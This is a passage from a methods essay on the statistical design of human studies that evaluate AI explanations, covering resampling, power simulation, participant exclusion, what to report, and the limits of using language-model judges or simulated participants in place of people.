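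Resampling, also called bootstrapping, is an alternative to a mixed-effects model. A computer randomly draws participants with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It draws the items in the same way, then recalculates the explanation effect from the sampled people's answers to the sampled items. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates form a 95% confidence interval.

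Resampling people and items separately works directly in percentage points and does not assume that skill follows a normal distribution, which is useful if participants fall into two clusters. But the interval alone doesn't show how much people differ in benefit. The method also counts the trial noise about three times, so intervals tend to be too wide if noise is the main source of error. With very few people, intervals can instead be too narrow. Resampling five participants understates the variance between people by a fifth on average, and no method of analysis can make up for so small a sample. Resampling single answers is a mistake because it treats answers from the same person as independent.

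### Planning by simulation

A formula becomes awkward once a study has unequal groups, dropouts or clusters of participants. Researchers can instead invent data with a computer and see how often their planned analysis finds the effect. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommended this for research on language technology. For the loan test, the steps would be:

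1. Assume an explanation effect and the standard deviations of uᵢ, wᵢ and vⱼ.
2. Draw a skill and a benefit for each imaginary participant and a difficulty for each item.
3. Calculate the chance of a correct answer for each participant and item, and draw the answers at random.
4. Analyse the invented data exactly as planned for the real data, and note whether the effect is significant and in the right direction.
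5. Repeat this many times. The share of successful repetitions is the power.

If the true power is 80%, an estimate from 200 repetitions has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so 1,000 or more repetitions are preferable. The assumptions matter more than the number of repetitions, and researchers should try several values for each assumption.

Card and colleagues applied the method to studies in which people rate computer-generated text. They collected 117 comparisons between a new system and the best existing one, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. In 57% of the experiments, three people rated each item, and 69% used 100 items or fewer. They had to estimate how much raters and items vary by fitting mixed-effects models to several large datasets, because papers rarely reported the variance between raters.

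They found that in typical datasets, where ratings varied a lot, the most common design of three workers and 100 items had enough power to detect only large differences between systems, of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. That is almost one point on a five-point scale. Even with less varied ratings, detecting a difference of 0.05 took ten or more workers per item.

In the more varied setting, adding workers to a study with only a few raises power more than adding items. The difference between systems varied with a standard deviation of 0.11 across workers and 0.14 across items, and single ratings had a residual standard deviation of 0.26. If three workers each rate 100 items from both systems, the variance of the estimated difference is 0.11²/3 + 0.14²/100 + 2 × 0.26²/300, or 0.0047. Variation between workers accounts for about 86% of this. The smallest difference detectable with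 80% power is 0.19, and unlimited items would lower it only to 0.18. Ten workers with the same 100 items would lower it to 0.11. The three-worker figures are optimistic, because the simulations set the significance threshold at 1.96 standard errors, which is too lenient for so few people.

Later surveys of explainable AI by Peters and Carman and by Suh and colleagues found similar gaps in planning and reporting. Neither repeated Card and colleagues' simulations, so they do not show how much statistical power the studies they covered had.

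Brysbaert and Stevens also prefer simulating data to using ready-made formulas. For the experiment with strings of letters, they used an online calculator to estimate that 80% power required 40 people and 96 words, allowing for lost data. When they drew random samples of 40 people and 100 words from the real data, power was only about 70%. They recommend at least 1,600 answers per condition, for example from 40 people and 40 words. That advice is for reaction times and differences of about 15 milliseconds, so a simulation test needs its own calculation.

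### Two large studies

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments on apartment prices, with 3,800 participants in total. They preregistered their hypotheses and used a small pilot to choose a sample size that would give the first experiment 80% power to detect a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed two versions of the model.

The simulation task needed far fewer people than this. People who saw the workings of the two-input model predicted its prices better than the other groups did, by 12 standard errors. If the true difference was that large, about 54 people in total would have given 80% power. The second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, gave nearly the same result. Some explanation effects are therefore large enough to detect clearly despite the differences between people.

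The large sample was more useful for testing whether people followed the transparent model more closely. The difference was not significant (p = .5), and if the pilot predicted the spread correctly, the data ruled out a difference of $50,000 in either direction.

But having thousands of participants does not make up for having too little variety in the items. The finding that transparency makes people worse at correcting a model's mistakes came from a few unusual apartments. In the first experiment, transparency clearly affected how far people departed from the model's price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, but not for one with two bathrooms. The researchers later added a very small apartment with three bathrooms and found the effect there too. The result is convincing for apartments with far too many bathrooms for their size, but it may not apply to other kinds of mistake.

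In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Shu, Guo and colleagues used many items as well as many people. They trained a language model to write hints that help people judge whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. They randomly assigned 1,277 volunteers to one of seven conditions and collected 14,789 answers about 678 texts. Mean accuracy was 63.8% with the new hints (95% confidence interval 62.2% to 65.3%), 55.2% with the best competing method and 50.2% without hints. The volunteers were classifying texts rather than predicting a model's behaviour, but the design would suit a simulation test.

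The researchers used a logistic mixed-effects model with intercepts for participants and texts. Its intervals are hardly wider than they would be if the answers were independent. The 325 people who saw the new hints gave 3,779 answers, which would then have a margin of 1.5 points, about the same as the published margin. If true accuracy had varied by 20 points between people, the margin would have been about 2.6 points. Participants therefore seem to have differed little in overall accuracy, perhaps because most of them could barely do the task. Design effects well above 1 are common, but researchers have to estimate them for each task.

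The intervals for each type of text are less trustworthy. Someone who tends to answer "human" will do well on texts by people and badly on texts by AI. The two effects largely cancel out in overall accuracy, but they make people's results differ more within each type. The model has only one intercept per participant, so it cannot represent this tendency. The interval for AI-written texts with the new hints, 58.5% to 63.0%, is therefore probably too narrow.

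The groups also ranged from 38 to 350 people, and the researchers did not run all seven conditions at the same time. Random assignment only balances conditions that are available together, and the website's visitors may have changed in between. The 8.6-point lead over the best competitor is probably too large for such a change to explain all of it.

### Removing weak performers

Removing participants who misunderstand the task or answer carelessly seems an easy way to reduce the spread. Fel and colleagues excluded 17 of their 191 participants for scoring significantly below chance, which means at most 21 correct answers to 57 questions with two options each. Only about 3% of people who guess score that low, or about 6 people if all 191 had guessed. Most of the 17 had therefore probably made a systematic mistake, such as choosing the image that the network favoured less.

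A rule that excludes people by their scores is risky because the explanation may have affected those scores. Suppose one person in ten misreads the question and always picks the opposite of what they believe. In a control group that can only guess, these people still score about 50%, so the rule rarely removes them. In a group whose explanation allows 70% accuracy, they score about 30%, and the rule removes nine out of ten of them. The exclusions raise this group's mean from 66% to almost 70% and leave the control group's nearly unchanged, so the explanation looks almost 4 percentage points more helpful than it would with everyone included.

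If these people simply misread the question, it is reasonable to argue that they did understand the model and that 70% is the better estimate. But some explanations systematically mislead people, as the saliency maps did in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment. The same rule would then remove the people whom the explanation had harmed most, and the two cases cannot be told apart from scores alone.

The 17 exclusions probably do not account for all of MACO's advantage. If people without synthetic images were right 60% of the time, the smaller of the two advantages over them would be about 15 points. Even if all 17 excluded people came from the two MACO groups and had averaged 30%, including them would reduce this advantage by about 8 points, leaving roughly half of it.

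Checking comprehension before random assignment is safer. Everyone reads the same instructions and answers questions about them, such as whether they should predict the right answer or the model's answer. Researchers then randomly assign only those who pass. The groups remain comparable because the explanation cannot have influenced who passed.

This is not always possible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues described a different model to each group, so they had to ask how many inputs the model used after assignment. Participants had to answer this question before they could continue. The five groups ended up with 247 to 256 people each, which suggests that the question did not make many more people leave one group than another, but the kinds of people who left may still have differed between groups.

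If researchers exclude people after assignment, they should fix the rule in advance and base it on information that the explanation cannot easily affect, such as answers to a few obvious practice items that are the same for everyone. The main analysis should include everyone assigned, and a second analysis should apply the exclusions. Finding problems in a pilot is better still. Fel and colleagues first tried their task on 42 people and found that even those without synthetic images were right 83% of the time, so the team changed which parts of the photographs it covered.

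### What to publish

A mean and a p-value are not enough for other researchers to plan a study. Card and colleagues could not determine the number of ratings per item in 34% of the experiments they surveyed, or the total number of workers in 28%. For a simulation test, the following figures would allow most of the calculations above:

| What to publish | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| People recruited, assigned and excluded in each condition, with reasons | Judge whether exclusions could have changed the result |
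| Number of items per person and in total, and how people received them | Separate trial noise from differences in skill, and see how far the result generalises |
| Mean and standard deviation of scores in each condition | Estimate τ² and plan a between-subjects study |
| In a within-subject study, the standard deviation of individual gains | Estimate ω² and plan another within-subject study |
| All variances and correlations from the mixed-effects model, with the coding of x | Simulate new studies, including variation between items |

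Standardised effect sizes are a poor substitute because they depend on the length of the test. In the data that Brysbaert and Stevens reanalysed, the same 16-millisecond effect had a d of 0.19 when they averaged each person's results over 20 words and 0.87 when they used all 420. In the loan example, dividing a 5-point gain by the standard deviation of individual gains gives a d of 0.17 with 5 items per condition and 0.41 with 80. Researchers can therefore plan a study from a published d only if they use the same number of items.

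Card and colleagues also recommend publishing the anonymised raw data and the analysis code. The data file for a simulation test needs only one row per answer, with the participant code, item code, condition, position in the test, participant's prediction and model's output. Other researchers can use this file to calculate every figure in the table, check the exclusions, and draw smaller samples of people and items to see how large their own study should be.

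## Using language models in place of human raters

A language model can take a simulation test by reading the same items and explanations as a human participant and predicting the output of the model being explained. A model judge costs little and can answer thousands of questions in a day. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, ran 6,588 simulated participants through 12 psychology experiments for between $0.20 and $10.37, depending on the model and the prompt. Using one judge for every prediction also removes the differences in skill between participants that would otherwise have to be averaged out.

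A language model judge may benefit from explanations differently than people do, so its results may not apply to them. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by 3 percentage points and the judge's by 15, from 65% to 80%. With 10,000 items in each condition, the judge's gain has a margin of error of about 1 point. The resulting interval of 14 to 16 points is precise but excludes the 3-point effect on people, and adding more items would only narrow it further.

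### Judges and people on the same task

Hong and Roth tested counterfactual simulation with both language-model judges and people. Three language models answered yes/no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained each answer either by reasoning step by step beforehand or by justifying it afterwards. Two judges then predicted the models' answers to follow-up questions. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gained an average of 30.2 points from step-by-step reasoning and 31.5 from justifications. The stronger judge, GPT-4.1, gained 14.9 and 15.6, because it already predicted better without explanations. The 28 human participants, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, went from 61.4% to 63.4%.

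Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no. In one condition, the weaker judge attempted 57% of the questions without explanations and 91% with them. Its overall accuracy rose by 33 points, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%.

With GPT-4's explanations, the weaker judge gained 30 points on average and the stronger one gained 17. If the judges had tossed a coin whenever they declined to answer, their gains would have been about 15 and 9 points. Those gains are still much larger than the human gain, but the explanations mainly made the judges more willing to answer.

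The human gain is also very uncertain. Hong and Roth do not say how many answers each phase contained, but 50 starting questions with seven follow-ups each would make 350. Nearly all the published accuracies for the seven kinds of follow-up are multiples of 2%, which fits 50 answers per kind. With 350 answers per phase, people would have given 215 correct answers without explanations and 222 with them. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −5 to 9 percentage points. With 700 answers per phase, the margin of error would still be about ±5 points.

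The same people apparently answered the same questions in both phases, which could make the estimate more precise. But a net gain of seven correct answers would be significant only if very few predictions had changed. For instance, it would be significant if eight predictions changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong (p = .04), but not if nine changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong (p = .07). This calculation ignores differences between people in how much they benefit, which could widen the confidence interval again.

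Hong and Roth nevertheless write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans", and conclude that people made "measurable accuracy gains". They report no significance test or confidence interval for these gains. In their results section, they are more careful and call the improvements modest and uneven. They also acknowledge that the small sample "limits statistical power for small effects". This caveat fits the data best, because the results are compatible with a useful gain, no gain or a small loss.

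The judges also did not predict individual people's answers. The weaker judge gave the same answer as people on 60% of the questions without explanations and 59% with them, and the stronger judge averaged 57% in both phases. Two predictors can agree this often just because both have some skill at the task. For example, if a judge is right 75% of the time, people are right 63% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 57% of yes/no questions. A good substitute would make mistakes on the same questions as people, and these results show little sign of that.

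Judges and people also differed on which types of question showed the most benefit from explanations. People gained most, 6 points, on follow-ups that added background facts to the original question. With GPT-4's explanations, both judges gained least on these questions, and the stronger judge gained 1 or 2 points. The human gain came from three extra correct answers out of 50, so the order of the question types may be due to chance. Still, a researcher who had used the stronger judge to choose questions would have dropped the type on which people gained most.

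### Differences between judges

Using a single judge removes the variance between participants only because there is one participant, and another judge may give a different result. Hong and Roth compared six kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* and repeated part of the test with a second judge. When predicting Llama-3's answers, the first judge, GPT-5-mini, gained 16.9 points from the most influential sentence, while the second, DeepSeek-R1, gained only 3.9. With 1,204 questions, this 13-point gap cannot be due to chance in which questions were chosen. Step-by-step reasoning gave the largest gain with both judges, at 24.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 17.9 for DeepSeek-R1.

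The judges may also have learned more about the subject than about the model. Llama-3 answered questions about a passage of text, but the judges saw only the questions, Llama-3's first answer and the explanation. An explanation that quoted the passage therefore gave them facts they lacked. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 4.5 points. Llama-3's step-by-step reasoning also helped GPT-5-mini predict the other two models, by 18.2 points on average. Only about a quarter of the 24-point gain was therefore specific to Llama-3. People who had read the passage would probably gain less from either kind of explanation. Hong and Roth leave open how closely the judges' predictions match people's.

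### Measuring the information in an explanation

A trained model can show whether an explanation contains useful information, even if the model does not imitate people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues proposed this approach, called SimEvals, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). Researchers assemble examples of exactly what a participant would see, such as an applicant's details and an explanation, and pair each with the correct answer. They train a machine-learning model on some of these examples and test it on others. If the model predicts the answer better with explanation A than with explanation B, A contains more usable information for that task.

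Chen and colleagues compared SimEvals with human results on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, for which they used human data from Hase and Bansal. In the second, people judged whether a model's output would rise if one input increased. In the third, they judged whether a model's training data contained a particular error. For these two tasks, the researchers recruited 20 online workers per condition, who each answered 15 test questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with 95% margins for people. A GAM is a model that people can read as a set of curves, one for each input.

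| Task | Explanation | Trained model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100 | 81.9 ± 8.8 |
| | Anchor | 94.7 | 75.8 ± 8.5 |
| | none | 85.7 | 70.7 ± 6.9 |
| Effect of raising an input | LIME | 99.2 | 69.4 ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 57.3 | 41.4 ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 57.3 | 45.7 ± 7.2 |
| | none | 57.9 | 48.6 ± 5.6 |
| Error in the training data | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 100 | 64.4 ± 7.2 |
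| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 ± 5.4 |
| | none | 67.3 | 40.7 ± 5.2 |

The second and third tasks provide good evidence that SimEvals can find large differences. For both the trained model and people, LIME was far ahead of the other explanations on the second task and well behind SHAP and GAM on the third. The first task adds little evidence, because Hase and Bansal's experiment was too small to establish that LIME is better than Anchor. The sizes of the effects differed between the model and people. On the third task, the model was right 76% of the time with LIME, but people did no better than guessing.

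The trained model's results also don't show how much people differ. On the second task, the margins imply that people's scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points with LIME and about 12 points without an explanation, which is what guessing on 15 questions would produce. Chen and colleagues think many but not all workers learned to use LIME. Someone who planned a human study from the trained model's 99% would expect nearly everyone to succeed.

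Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between explanations may not generalise to people, and that the trained model does not account for human biases. They recommend using SimEvals to choose what to test in a human study.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared SimEvals with an earlier experiment in which professional fraud analysts judged whether online purchases were fraudulent. The analysts' errors cost 9.2% of the possible revenue when they saw only a fraud model's score, and between 9.7% and 11.6% with three kinds of explanation. The SimEvals lost 9.7% with the score alone and 7.1% to 10.3% with explanations. Neither analysts nor SimEvals did significantly better with explanations, but both comparisons had limited power, so this agreement is weak evidence that SimEvals predict what helps analysts. For individual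 purchases, the SimEvals predicted the analysts' decisions about as well as the fraud model's score did.

### A benchmark without human participants

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) automates the simulation test. The benchmark has yes/no questions on 12 topics, including hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and harmful requests. GPT-4 receives ten questions with another model's answers and explanations, then estimates how likely that model is to answer yes to a new question. GPT-4 does not receive an explanation for the new question, since that could give away the answer. Many new questions contain phrases that did not appear in the training examples, which makes it harder to succeed by copying the answers to similar questions.

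Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation on two small language models. On average, none improved GPT-4's predictions compared with the same examples without explanations. To check whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, the researchers also built an artificial model whose workings they knew. A rough description of how it worked reduced GPT-4's prediction error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16, on a scale where 0 is perfect. GPT-4 can therefore use an explanation that contains the right information, at least for a simple model.

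The researchers then had ten people make predictions on five of the topics, with each person working for 40 hours. On average across these topics, no kind of explanation clearly helped people or GPT-4. But in questions about hiring, two kinds helped people and not GPT-4, which had almost no room for improvement because its error was already 0.02 without explanations. GPT-4 also predicted better than people on nearly all topics. Mills and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is more likely to miss a real benefit to people than to show a false one, and they do not offer it as a replacement for human tests. Using stronger models as judges may miss more of these benefits, because explanations have less room to improve their predictions.

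### Simulated participants

Researchers can prompt a language model to play many different people instead of using one judge. Liu and colleagues tested how well this reproduces human behaviour, using 12 experiments published between 1946 and 2003. They chose 45 hypotheses that later human research supported, and ran ten models with four kinds of prompt. Where the original experiment had found an effect in a particular direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. When the direction was right and the human effect was not very small, 54% of simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. So roughly a quarter of the simulated results had the right direction and approximately the right size.

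In one experiment, people choose between two ways to fight a disease, one with a certain outcome and one with a risky outcome. Most prefer the certain option when the wording emphasises lives saved and the risky one when it emphasises deaths. The simulated participants often chose the certain option under both wordings. In another experiment, students rated other students as 1.71 points more comfortable with campus drinking than themselves. The median gap in the simulations was 0.63 points.

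Some disagreement is normal even between two human experiments. Liu and colleagues calculated how well exact repetitions with new people would agree with the originals if the published effects were correct. They scored agreement on whether effects exist and in which direction, from 0 to 1. The repetitions would average 0.85, while the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.59. None of the 12 experiments was a simulation test. Most of the models were small or cheap, so larger models might do better. But these famous experiments were probably described in the models' training data, which should have made them easier to reproduce than a new study.

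### Whether personas reproduce human differences

Random variation in a model's answers does not reproduce the differences between people. Suppose a judge predicts 65% of the loan model's decisions correctly, and researchers run it 50 times on 20 items with some randomness in its answers. All 50 simulated participants have the same true accuracy, so τ² is zero. Their scores have a standard deviation of at most 11 points, and less if the judge tends to repeat its answers. If people's true accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points, their scores on the same test would have a standard deviation of 22 points.

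Personas, which are descriptions of imaginary people in the prompt, may add stable differences between simulated raters. Liu and colleagues compared four prompts: one with no description, one telling the model to act as a human participant, one that added age, gender and education or background, and one that added a life story. Compared with no description, agreement with human results fell by 0.017 with the instruction, rose by 0.034 with the demographic details and fell by 0.007 with the life story, but all three confidence intervals include zero. Life stories improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and reduced it on 11. Rewording the demographic prompt changed agreement by up to 0.13 in one experiment.

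These scores measure agreement about average effects. Liu and colleagues worked from published summaries, so they could not check whether the simulated answers varied as much as people's. Demographic personas also may not reproduce most of the variation in a simulation test. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, age, gender, education and prior knowledge together explained only 22% of the variance in people's accuracy. A model acting out a persona may also rely on stereotypes, for example by making older people predict badly.

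Researchers can check whether differences between personas are stable by giving each persona two long tests with different items. If the personas that score well on the first test also score well on the second, the differences are stable; otherwise, the personas only add noise. The simulated τ² and ω² should also match the human estimates, and the same kinds of people should score low or benefit most in both. Matching the standard deviation is not enough, because researchers could produce any spread by telling some personas to answer carelessly.

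### Uses before a human study

Simulated participants are useful for testing the software, the data file and the analysis code. If the researchers discard the simulated answers, they don't need to validate them against answers from people.

Researchers can also use a judge to find faulty items. If the judge predicts the output from the explanation alone, the explanation probably gives the answer away. If it predicts an item easily without an explanation, people may too. Researchers should make the judge guess every time. In Hong and Roth's study, people without explanations correctly predicted 76% of the follow-ups with a substituted word, while the stronger judge scored only 31% to 35% on such questions for GPT-4, mostly because it declined to answer. Researchers can run a pilot in which people answer some items that the judge flagged and some that it did not, to check whether the same items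 are difficult for both.

Using a language model as a judge to screen explanation techniques needs more validation. A technique that doesn't help the judge may not help people either, but this inference holds only if the judge can use a good explanation and has room to improve. Researchers can test the first condition with an explanation known to be informative, as Mills and colleagues did, and the second by measuring the judge's accuracy without explanations. They should also use several judges. The human study should include at least one rejected technique, so that researchers can find out if the screening removed something useful. A large gain for the judge is a reason to test a technique on people, but it does not predict how much they will gain.

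If a language model will read the explanations in practice, for example to monitor another model, its own accuracy is what matters. The test then needs no human validation, but it should use the same model that will do the monitoring, because language models differ as judges.

Using a judge for the final ranking would require evidence that it ranks techniques in the same order as people do, and small human studies cannot provide that evidence. If two techniques truly differ by 2 points, as in the earlier loan example, a judge that always picked the better one would agree with only 69% of human studies with 50 people per group, while a coin toss would agree with 50%. It would take about 50 independent comparisons, or 5,000 people, to distinguish this judge from a coin toss with 80% power. If the techniques differed by 10 points, human studies of this size would give the right order 99% of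 the time and a handful of comparisons would be enough, but they would show only that the judge can detect large differences.
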